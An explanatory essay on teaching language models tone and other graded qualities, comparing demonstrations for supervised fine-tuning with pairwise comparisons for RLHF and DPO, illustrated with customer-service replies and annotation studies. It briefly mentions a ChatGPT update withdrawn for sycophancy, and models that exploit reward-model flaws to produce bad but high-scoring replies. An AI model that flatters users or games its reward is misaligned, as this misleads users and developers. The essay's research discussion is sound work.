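# Teaching Language Models Tone and Other Graded Qualities: Demonstrations and Pairwise Comparisons

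## Graded qualities and the two ways of teaching them

Developers often want to make a language model warmer, more formal or less wordy without changing what it knows. They do this by training it further on material from people, which can be replies for the model to copy or judgements about which of two replies is better. Both kinds can shift a model's tone, but the published advice on which to use is hard to reconcile.

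Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' messages. One customer writes: "My parcel was due on Monday and it still isn't here. When will I get it?" The parcel is at the depot, and a van will bring it on Thursday. Here are four replies that give those facts, in order of warmth.

| Level of warmth | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1, curt | At the depot. Delivery Thursday. |
| 2, pleasant | Thank you for your message. Your parcel is at our depot and will reach you on Thursday. |
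| 3, warm | I'm sorry you've been waiting since Monday. Your parcel is at our depot and will reach you on Thursday. Thanks for bearing with us. |
| 4, effusive | Oh no, I am SO sorry!! You have been an absolute star, waiting since Monday! Your lovely parcel is at our depot and will reach you on Thursday, and we can't wait for you to open it! Thank you, thank you, thank you! |

The company wants level 3. Its managers find the curt reply rude, the pleasant one a bit like a form letter, and the effusive one embarrassing.

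Warmth is a graded quality, meaning a property of a text that comes in degrees. Formality, concision, humour and vividness are others. The numbers are a convenience, since warmth doesn't come in exactly four steps. Most readers would put the four replies in the same order, but nobody could say whether the step from curt to pleasant is as big as the step from warm to effusive.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested how well models can write at such levels on request. They used six qualities (humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality), each on a scale from 0 for none to 4 for the most. Three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote a text at each of the five levels. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, then compared the texts in pairs and picked the one with more of the quality. The researchers turned these picks into a ranking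 and measured its correlation with the intended order, where 1 means perfect agreement and around 0 means no relation. Across models and tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 for formality but from −0.02 to 0.92 for clarity, perhaps because models have had little practice at being unclear on purpose.

### Level and direction

In that experiment, GPT-4.1 had to identify the more formal text, but not to judge whether more formality would be better. The level of a quality is how much of it a reply has, and the direction is whether more or less of it would be better. A good deal of confusion about teaching tone comes from failing to distinguish the two.

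Making a reply about the parcel clearer almost always improves it, as it does for most writing other than riddles or diplomatic notes. Warmth and length are best at a middle level, so whether to increase or reduce them depends on the reply. The pleasant reply should be warmer, and the effusive reply should be cooler. The best level also depends on the reader and the occasion. A customer whose parcel held flowers for a funeral probably needs a different reply from one who ordered printer paper.

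According to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025), OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 for being "too sycophantic", and later that year made its GPT-5 model warmer after users complained that it felt cold. Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) isn't quite the same as warmth, so the two corrections don't lie on exactly one scale, but they do suggest that a model shouldn't be made friendlier without limit. In December 2025 OpenAI let users choose more, less or default warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes. Researchers have built finer controls. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes sliders for qualities such as enthusiasm and playfulness. In one of its examples, a plain textbook explanation of what a language model is gets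 a more playful version that compares the model to "a super-smart digital brain".

All four replies about the parcel are correct according to the depot's records. The customer's question determines the facts of the answer but leaves the tone almost entirely open, so an accurate reply can still lose the company a customer. For the same reason, a developer can't train tone by checking answers against a key, as one can with arithmetic.

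Graded qualities also tend to vary together. The curt reply has five words and the effusive one has 43, so anyone who picks the warmer of two replies in this set also picks the longer one. Models have a related difficulty controlling two qualities at once. In the story-writing task of Labroo and colleagues, the correlation for humour in the Llama model fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness. For the Qwen model it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the difficulty varies a lot between models, all of which are small by current standards.

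### From people's judgements to a trained model

A language model can be treated here as a probability distribution over replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives the standard account. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

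The model gives some probability to an enormous number of answers to the parcel question, and any exact wording is very unlikely. The company cares about the total probability of all the replies at each level of warmth. A general-purpose model might put most of the probability on pleasant replies, with a little on the curt, warm and effusive ones. Teaching the model warmth at level 3 means moving probability onto warm replies, preferably without moving any onto replies that promise the wrong day.

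A developer pays or asks people, called annotators, to write or judge replies for use in training. A demonstration is a reply for the model to imitate, such as a warm answer to the parcel question. An annotator can write one or pick one from existing replies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of the demonstrated replies. The model will rarely receive the same customer message again, but SFT adjusts the same parameters that produce its other answers. With enough consistent demonstrations, its replies to new questions therefore get warmer too.

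In a pairwise comparison, the annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, without writing anything herself. Developers have two main ways to use these marks to change a model.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a single score, so that replies annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. This step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Reward models have flaws, and a language model trained hard enough against one can produce bad replies that score highly. Developers therefore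 keep the language model close to a reference model, the version from which preference training started, with a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the language model's probabilities move away from the reference model's, and a number called β sets its weight.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one, relative to those odds in the reference model. β also controls how close the trained model stays to the reference model here. Whichever method they use, developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's replies to another's.

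Demonstrations and comparisons contain different information, as Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, explains. A demonstration can show the right tone, length and detail at once, but it doesn't show which of its features distinguish it from another acceptable answer. A comparison shows that one reply is better than a particular alternative, but not whether the preferred reply is ideal or the rejected one is bad.

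A demonstration shows the model an example at one level of a quality. The warm reply shows what level 3 looks like, but not whether a slightly warmer reply would have been better or worse. A comparison shows which direction is better without showing how far to go. If an annotator prefers the warm reply to the pleasant one, the model is taught to be warmer than pleasant, and nothing in that pair discourages the effusive reply. To mark the upper limit, the company also needs pairs in which the warm reply beats the effusive one. Raschka similarly observes that a good reply paired with a slightly wordier, rejected one gives more information about the desired length than the good reply does by itself.

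### What the published advice recommends

The company has to decide which kind of data to collect. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques*, a guide for developers published in June 2025, illustrates the problem. It has a table of what each fine-tuning method is good and bad for. These are the entries that bear on tone.

| Method | Good for | Not good for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | "Customizing response structure or tone" | "Tasks with subjective quality" |
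| DPO | "Aligning model outputs with subjective preferences (tone, politeness)" | "Tasks without clear human preference signals" |

A developer could use this table to defend either choice. According to the first row, SFT is good for tone but unsuitable for tasks of subjective quality, yet the second row counts tone among subjective preferences. On a charitable reading, "customizing tone" means giving the model a manner that the company can write out in examples, while "subjective quality" covers tasks where people know a good answer only when they see it. That distinction is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't draw it, and warmth at level 3 seems to fit both descriptions.

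The guide contains no experiment that could settle the question. Its one worked example, a brand voice for a fictional company, uses DPO alone. The scoring scale gives the most enthusiastic replies the top mark, so a reply could not lose points for being too enthusiastic.

Later documentation doesn't clear this up. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists chat messages "with the right tone and style" under DPO and doesn't list tone under SFT. Yet on its supervised fine-tuning page, OpenAI promises a model that more reliably produces "your desired style and content". Microsoft's advice is similarly split. Its fine-tuning overview names style and tone among the best uses of SFT, while *Direct preference optimization (preview)* recommends DPO where there is no clear-cut correct answer and tone or style matters. Some of this inconsistency is surely due to different people writing different pages.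 Still, if either method were plainly useless for tone, someone would probably have noticed and removed the recommendation.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service for which it wrote this advice. According to its published timeline, it stopped accepting training jobs on May 7, 2026 from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, which it says will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who tunes either of them on the last day will have about a week to use the result. Anyone who trains a model, on any platform, will still have to choose between the two kinds of data.

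Textbooks tend to favour comparisons. Liu and colleagues give the standard account of why SFT isn't enough, listing tone, along with politeness, creativity and safety, among the properties that are "difficult to specify as a single 'correct' response". This describes tone accurately, because hundreds of different replies to the parcel question would count as level 3, and no annotator could single out one as the correct warm reply.

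This doesn't clearly count against demonstrations. A sentence usually has many good translations, yet OpenAI lists "nuanced translation" as one of the best uses of SFT. A demonstration only has to be a fair sample of the right answers, and training on many such samples can raise the probability of warm replies in general. Liu and colleagues credit SFT with teaching a model the "desired response style" a paragraph before they list its limits, and Raschka argues that consistent demonstrations of a professional tone may solve the problem without any comparisons.

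The textbook claim is easier to defend in a more modest form, in which demonstrations get the model roughly right and comparisons correct what is still off. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* comes close to this view. It recommends comparisons for subjective preferences that are hard to define "through supervised fine-tuning alone", but tells developers to begin with SFT on the preferred replies and then train on the comparisons. OpenAI recommends the same order. Raschka would add the second stage only after measuring a specific failure that pairs can capture, since it brings its own costs and risks. For the company, that failure might be a model that has learned to apologize nicely but gushes in one reply out of five.

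Another of the review's arguments for comparisons is that annotators often find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one themselves.

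## What annotators do when they write and when they compare

The most common reason for preferring comparisons is probably that judging is easier than writing. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, lists this among the core intuitions for why the method works. The claim seems plausible, but Lambert cites no experiment for it, and annotators might judge quickly and badly. For a quality such as warmth, how consistently people do each task and what kinds of mistakes they make matter more than which task is easier.

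### Writing a demonstration

An annotator who writes demonstrations starts with a prompt, which she may have to invent. She reads the developer's guidelines, writes a reply and hands it to a reviewer, who approves it, corrects it or sends it back.

OpenAI collected demonstrations for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), which draws on OpenAI's own account, the company recruited about 40 annotators through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them on the project and wrote detailed instructions for each task. The annotators added their own prompts to a set from customers of an earlier model, then wrote replies to the combined set of about 13,000 prompts.

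Meta published more about the people who wrote for its Llama 2 models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four entrance tests. One covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed 90% on its first part to continue. Another had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. In the last test, candidates wrote replies to at least six prompts, and Meta's researchers marked the replies by hand.

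Successful candidates wrote both the prompts and the replies. The guidelines asked for replies that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority. Reviewers approved a reply only if it fitted the conversation, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no language errors and broke no safety rules. They could fix small faults themselves, including those of style, and they sent back replies with larger ones, adding comments. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540.

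The guidelines don't settle how warm a reply should be. All four answers to the parcel question are informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. A strict reviewer might add some verbs to the curt answer and delete a few exclamation marks from the effusive one, but the guidelines don't favour the warm answer over the pleasant one. The writer decides whether to greet the customer, whether to apologize and how to sign off. A former hotel receptionist will probably decide differently from someone who used to write boiler manuals, even if both follow the guidelines.

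The company could reduce this variation by printing the four replies in its guidelines and marking the third as the target. Annotators would still have to work out how level 3 sounds when the parcel is lost or the customer is swearing. Annotators could also edit a model's drafts instead of writing from scratch. That would probably make the replies more alike, but it would also pull them towards the tone of the drafts, because people tend to correct errors and leave wording that is only a bit cool.

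Lambert says early training relied heavily on carefully written human answers. Apart from preferences, developers now use human data mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do, by his account. Answering a customer about a parcel is hardly such a task, so a company that wants its own tone may still have to ask its staff to write some examples.

### Why Meta's researchers came to favour comparisons

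Touvron and colleagues say that many of them began the project preferring demonstrations, because each one contains more information than a comparison, but they ended up arguing for comparisons. They say that even proficient annotators differ a lot in how they write. A model trained on their replies learns this variety, including the worst of it, and its performance can't exceed that of the most skilled annotators. People are "arguably" more consistent when they compare. They can also recognize a better reply than they could write, much as someone who can't paint can still criticize a painting.

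This argument is plausible, but Meta measured very little of it. Touvron and colleagues give no figure for how much their annotators' writing varied. They report that data from different vendors led to "markedly different" performance, again without numbers, and the cause could have been accuracy as easily as style. People obviously write in different tones, but the size of the variation matters, because if 19 demonstrations out of 20 are at level 3, the company has little to fix.

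The claim that a model learns the worst demonstrations follows from how SFT works, since SFT doesn't distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones. A model that reproduced its data faithfully would gush about as often as its annotators did. As evidence, Touvron and colleagues chart the scores of successive versions of their model, and the worst replies gradually disappear as RLHF proceeds. The chart shows that the SFT model wrote some bad replies, but not that it learned them from bad demonstrations, since models also make mistakes of their own. And because RLHF trains a model to score well on a reward model, a rise in such scores would be weak evidence about where the bad replies came from.

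The claim that the best annotators' skill limits the model's performance is less certain. A model that copied its annotators exactly would write like a typical one, not like the best, so the claim is too generous to SFT in that respect. It may also be too strict, since the model has learned from an enormous amount of text by other people. The researchers came closest to measuring this when they compared human-written replies with the SFT model's by hand on 180 examples. They found the model's replies "often competitive" but gave no rate. This suggests that demonstrations had worked rather well and that more of them might not have added much.

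A ceiling would matter more for some qualities than for others. Few annotators can write something very funny or describe a harbour vividly, but almost any of them can write "I'm sorry you've been waiting since Monday" once they know the company wants it.

The claim that people can judge better writing than they can produce is based on an analogy with art. It is probably true of tone, since many people who can't write a good business letter can recognize a rude one. A developer could test the claim by having the same annotators write and compare replies to the same prompts, then measuring how much the tone varied in each task, but Touvron and colleagues report no such test.

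Even if people judge better than they write, a developer can make use of that better judgement without training on comparisons. Meta's reviewers judged replies that other people had written and used those judgements to improve the demonstrations. The parcel company could collect three drafts for each prompt, ask an editor to choose the best, and use only that one for SFT.

### Comparing two replies

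For the comparison task, a Llama 2 annotator again wrote a prompt. Two variants of the model answered it, and she had to choose one of the answers according to Meta's criteria. She then rated her choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 50 for every demonstration.

Other developers use different scales. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so annotators must choose one reply. Developers have often ignored how strongly annotators preferred a reply and trained only on which one they preferred.

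The grades annotators give for the strength of a preference contain information. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one reply significantly better. It agreed on only 54.7% of the pairs where they had chosen the weakest grade, compared with 50% for guessing. An annotator forced to choose between two polite answers about a parcel that differ by little more than a comma will choose almost at random.

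The wording of the question probably matters more than the scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project on training style from comparisons, asked annotators about one quality at a time. They read a book excerpt and four possible continuations. In one task they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in another the most "vividly descriptive". The instructions for the descriptive task were to count only physical details and to consider both their number and their vividness.

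If the parcel company asked which reply was warmest, most annotators would choose the effusive one, so the company would learn about level but not direction. If it asked which reply was better, an annotator might choose the warm reply because she liked its rhythm or it was longer than the pleasant one. A narrower question would be which of two replies with the same facts comes closer to the tone of a level 3 sample.

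Both practice and theory support asking annotators narrow questions. Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately so it could give annotators specific guidelines for each. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of what annotators are for, Coyne (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the procedure for each to suit its purpose.

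A developer also has to decide who should judge the replies. In Meta's procedure, the person who wrote the prompt also chose between the replies. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising an open question about whether these should be different people, so that training doesn't reward flattery. Annotators may find it harder to tell that a reply is too warm when it praises their own question.

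### How often annotators agree

Ziegler and colleagues had several people answer some of the same questions, then calculated how often two people chose the same text out of four.

| Who chose | Most positive continuation | Best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author of the paper and a hired annotator | 44% | 38% |
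| Two authors of the paper | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text also puts agreement between authors at about 60%, but it lists agreement between authors and hired annotators as 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries. In the appendix, those are the rates of agreement between two hired annotators. The main text probably takes them from the wrong row, though only the researchers could confirm that.

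Agreement was only 38%, but the task was hard. The four texts often came from a single model and could be very similar, and two people with the same two favourites could still disagree about which was best. The figure can't fairly be compared with agreement rates for choices between two replies, where guessing alone gives 50% rather than 25%. On sentiment, agreement between two authors was about halfway from chance to perfect, while agreement between two hired annotators was about a sixth of the way. The authors knew exactly what they had meant by the question, so some of the difference was probably due to understanding or effort rather than taste.

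Ziegler and colleagues could still use such choices to train a model's style. The figures don't show whether comparing is more consistent than writing, because nobody measured how consistently the same annotators wrote.

An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which caused the researchers more trouble than choices did, though ratings in principle give more information. Two good annotators would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the numbers before combining them. Many ratings clustered on values such as 7 and 8, which let careless annotators pass quality checks by following simple strategies. The ratings also tended to drift during training as annotators got used to the changing model's output, so the same score could mean different things at different times.

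Ziegler and colleagues report these problems without figures. The study designs and numbers are in research on measurement, some of it much older than language models.

### Turning choices into a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published what he called the law of comparative judgment, a way of deriving a numerical scale from choices between pairs. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use its most popular version. Each item has a true score, w. When someone compares items A and B, she perceives the difference between their scores plus a random error. The error follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and she chooses A if the total is positive. It follows that

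P(A chosen over B) = Φ((w_A − w_B) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If 84% of annotators call the warm parcel reply warmer than the pleasant one, and 98% call the effusive reply warmer than the warm one, then under this model the first gap is about one σ and the second about two. The step from warm to effusive is therefore roughly twice as big as the step from pleasant to warm. The researchers infer the size of each step from how often annotators disagree, so no single annotator could have provided it.

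If all the annotators agree, the data show which reply is warmer but hardly limit how much warmer it could be. Comparisons also can't show whether even the warmest reply is warm enough, because adding 10 to every score leaves every difference unchanged. To find out, the company would have to include a reply whose level it already knows. The Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with a slightly different one that makes the calculations easier, has the same limitation.

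Shah and colleagues tested whether scores are at least as informative as comparisons, as one might expect, since scoring two replies also ranks them and shows the size of the gap between them. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to choose between items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into choices and compared the errors.

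| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
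| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In every task, people made fewer errors when they compared two things than when they scored each one. People don't compare by scoring each thing and subtracting, so choices computed from their scores may not match the choices they make directly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that converting scores into choices would lose nothing only if scores and direct choices had the same random variation, and they don't.

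For taglines, the case closest to tone, comparing reduced error only from 31% to 29%. "Error" here means disagreement between workers, because they judged originality, clarity and relevance, which have no correct answers. The large gains came with physical quantities such as distance, where many people don't know the number but can tell which of two is bigger. The times also need careful reading because they cover whole tasks, in which workers gave one answer per pair when comparing and one per item when scoring.

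A comparison also has only two possible outcomes, so it has to be more reliable than a score to be as useful. Shah and colleagues showed that with n judgements of d items, the smallest achievable average squared error from scores is dσ²/n, where σ here is the typical error in a score. For comparisons, σ is replaced by the typical error in a comparison, and the expression is multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Comparisons therefore give more accurate results when their errors are small enough. The theorem can't be used to work out how small in practice, because its upper limit for that factor is at least 400,000 times its lower limit. The researchers sensibly advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers. For tone, a company could use replies that its managers have already ranked.

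### Words, tweets and repeated ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested two ways of measuring a quality closer to tone, how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In one, 20 people rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, called best–worst scaling, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the percentage of times people pick it as most positive minus the percentage of times they pick it as most negative.

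The method requires far fewer judgements than comparing every pair, which would take 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 replies. Picking the warmest and coolest replies in a set of four determines the order of five of its six pairs. If an annotator picks the effusive parcel reply as warmest and the curt one as coolest, only the order of the pleasant and warm replies remains unknown. The company cares most about that pair, so it would need other sets in which one of those two replies is the warmest or coolest.

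To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the judgements at random into halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the resulting rankings. With all the data, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the annotations that ratings needed.

The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. A whole reply is harder to place on a scale than a phrase, so comparisons might have a bigger advantage for replies. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) describes using best–worst scaling on whole tweets, so the method is at least practical for short messages.

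When the same workers rated 180 of the terms a second time, minutes to days later, 37% of their ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes were more frequent after longer intervals. Kiritchenko and Mohammad don't report a similar test of best–worst choices, so this result doesn't show that comparisons are more consistent. The two methods used the same number of annotations but may not have required the same amount of work. Each best–worst annotation required reading four terms and answering two questions, and the researchers didn't measure the mental effort involved.

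Ratings and direct choices can also conflict on the same pair of replies. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) defines a measure of this for language models. For two replies to the same instruction, it converts the ratings into "response 1", "response 2" or "equal", and counts the pair as consistent only if the direct choice is the same.

This measure counts both tied ratings and reversals as inconsistent. An annotator might give the pleasant and the warm reply 5 out of 7 each, then choose the warm one when she sees them together. Another might rate the pleasant reply higher and then choose the warm one. Only the second annotator has reversed her judgement. The first may have noticed a difference that was too small to show on the rating scale.

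### What side-by-side display can distort

That extra sensitivity can also be a drawback. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee has studied how people's judgments differ when they see options together (joint evaluation) and when they see one alone (separate evaluation). His work suggests that seeing two replies together can magnify differences that someone reading only one would never notice. An annotator might prefer the warm parcel reply because it ends with "Thanks for bearing with us" and the other doesn't, but a customer who sees only the other reply may not notice that the line is missing.

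Magnifying a small improvement does little harm if customers would have the same preference, only weaker. It does more harm when a difference that stands out side by side outweighs one that matters more to a customer reading a single reply. For example, an extra apology is easy to spot in a pair, while slightly false enthusiasm may be harder to spot but could irritate a customer who gets it every week. Rating single replies is closer to the customer's situation, but it brings back the drift and the clusters of 7s and 8s. The company could reasonably use comparisons for training and then check the trained model by showing customers one reply at a time.

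The order of replies can also affect judgements, since a judge may favour whichever comes first. Ziegler and colleagues randomized the order of texts in their final evaluation, and Touvron and colleagues did the same when they used GPT-4 as a judge. Randomizing stops position from consistently helping one system, although it doesn't make any individual judgement fairer. With a random order, an annotator who always chose the first reply would add only noise.

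Length is harder to deal with, because randomizing the order doesn't remove its effect. Lambert lists a preference for long replies among the known biases in comparison data, along with flattery and the disproportionate influence of a reply's opening. He considers length easier to detect and correct than flattery. A developer can pair replies of similar length, or sometimes make the warmer reply the shorter one. Demonstrations have the same problem, because if annotators use more words when they try to be warm, a model trained on their replies will learn to write longer replies too.

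Annotators may also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of theirs judged summaries mainly by whether the sentences were copied from the original text, which is quick to check and usually means that the summary is accurate. A tired annotator judging warmth might count apologies. Such shortcuts are a problem because they can raise agreement between annotators. Two people who both count apologies will agree very well, and a developer who looks only at agreement will think they are judging warmth well.

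Annotators may also understand a task and do it carefully but disagree because they like different things. Coyne argues that how a developer should treat such disagreement depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement to more cases, the developer can test them against the designers' answers and treat disagreement as noise. If they are providing evidence about what the public likes, the disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know, so the share of people who prefer each reply is more useful than the majority's choice. Coyne also considers a role in which annotators represent the public and have some authority to decide how a system should behave. He doesn't think high agreement is a sensible test of that role either.

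Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for Ziegler and colleagues, mixed in questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This is a good way to remove careless people, but it can also remove careful people with unusual taste. Losing them could mislead the parcel company if it wanted to know what its customers like. Its managers have already chosen level 3, though, so its annotators are there to apply the managers' judgement.

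More annotators won't necessarily help. Suppose half of them like level 2 best, half like level 4 best, and everyone prefers whichever reply is closer to their favourite. Comparisons between any two of levels 2, 3 and 4 will then split evenly, so the data won't favour any of the three. Demonstrations from the same people would teach the model to write at level 2 about half the time and at level 4 the other half.

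## What supervised fine-tuning learns from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated replies more probable by lowering a quantity that researchers call the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ)

θ is the model's parameters and N is the number of demonstrations. The i-th message is xᵢ, the t-th token of its demonstrated reply is yᵢ,ₜ, and the tokens before that one are yᵢ,<ₜ. π_θ is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the message and the tokens before it. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the inner sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply. The loss would be zero if the model assigned probability 1 to every demonstrated reply.

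The formula has no term for warmth or reply quality, so SFT learns from bad demonstrations as readily as from good ones.

### Why the ideal model copies the annotators' mixture

Suppose the parcel company has an unlimited supply of demonstrations, and let p(y | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator answers message x with reply y. The average loss on that message is then

E[−log π_θ(y | x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π_θ).

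The first term, the entropy H(p), measures how much the annotators' replies vary and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators'. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every reply the same probability as the annotators do.

If the model matches the probability of every reply, it also matches the total probability of each level of warmth. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations are curt, 40% pleasant, 40% warm and 10% effusive. The ideal SFT model writes replies in the same shares. On a scale from 1 (curt) to 4 (effusive), its average is 2.5, like the annotators', but it reaches that average by mixing levels, not by writing replies halfway between pleasant and warm. One customer in five gets a curt or effusive reply, which the managers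 would find rude or embarrassing.

The loss on a reply splits into a part for its level and a part for its wording given that level. The table shows the level part, in natural logarithms, for three models. The first model is a general-purpose one that mostly writes pleasant replies.

| Model | Shares at levels 1 to 4 | Loss on the mixed demonstrations | Loss if every demonstration is warm |
|---|---|---|---|
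| Before training | 10%, 70%, 15%, 5% | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| Copies the mixture | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Almost always warm | 3%, 3%, 91%, 3% | 2.14 | 0.09 |

The company wants the model in the last row, which has the highest loss of the three on the mixed demonstrations. If the company already had that model, training it on those demonstrations would make it produce curt and effusive replies again.

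Nothing in the mixed data shows that level 3 is better than level 2. One team of annotators might aim for level 3 and often fall short, while another aims for level 2 and often overshoots. Both teams could write the same thousand replies, and SFT would produce the same model from either set.

If every demonstration is a warm, level 3 reply, the ideal model always writes warm replies. The model's probabilities add up to 100%, so making warm replies more likely makes all others less likely. Effusive replies disappear even though no annotator marked one as bad. The company supplies the direction by choosing which replies to include. If 400 of its 1,000 mixed demonstrations are warm, it can keep those and either rewrite or discard the other 600.

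Even these data can't show which mistakes are worse. A model that writes 90% warm and 10% pleasant replies has the same level loss, 0.11, as one that writes 90% warm and 10% effusive replies, though the managers would probably much prefer the first.

Real models only approximate this ideal, because their training data usually contains one reply to each message and they have to generalize from it. Generalizing can help if the split between the 40% of replies that are pleasant and the 40% that are warm follows a sensible rule. For example, annotators may be pleasant to people with routine questions and warm to people who have been waiting, which the model can learn. But if the tone depends on which annotator was working that day, the model can't predict it and can only reproduce the mixture.

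The company can also change the mixture when the model writes by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature acts on tokens rather than directly on the four levels, but as a rough guide, applying a temperature of 0.5 to the levels would square each share and rescale the results, giving about 3%, 47%, 47% and 3%. A low temperature might remove most of the curt and effusive replies, but it couldn't break the tie between pleasant and warm.

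### Fine-tuning on an author's books

The theory suggests that SFT should work well when the demonstrations are consistent and good. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested something close to this with literary style. Each model's demonstrations all came from one acclaimed author, so they were far more uniform than demonstrations written by many annotators.

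The researchers chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of these authors. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 passages. The instructions for each passage contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and wrote 50 passages each.

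The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's e-books and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words, leaving out from the training data the passage that the human writers had been asked to recreate. GPT-4o described the content of each extract, and the researchers used the description as the prompt and the extract as the demonstration. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one new passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations.

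The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements of the pairs without knowing where the passages came from, and the writers never judged their own work. For style, the judges saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it. For quality, they saw only the two imitations and chose the better-written one.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Prompted models: AI chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Fine-tuned models: AI chosen |
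|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers choose between two passages, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that trained writers chose the AI passage a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models can be calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

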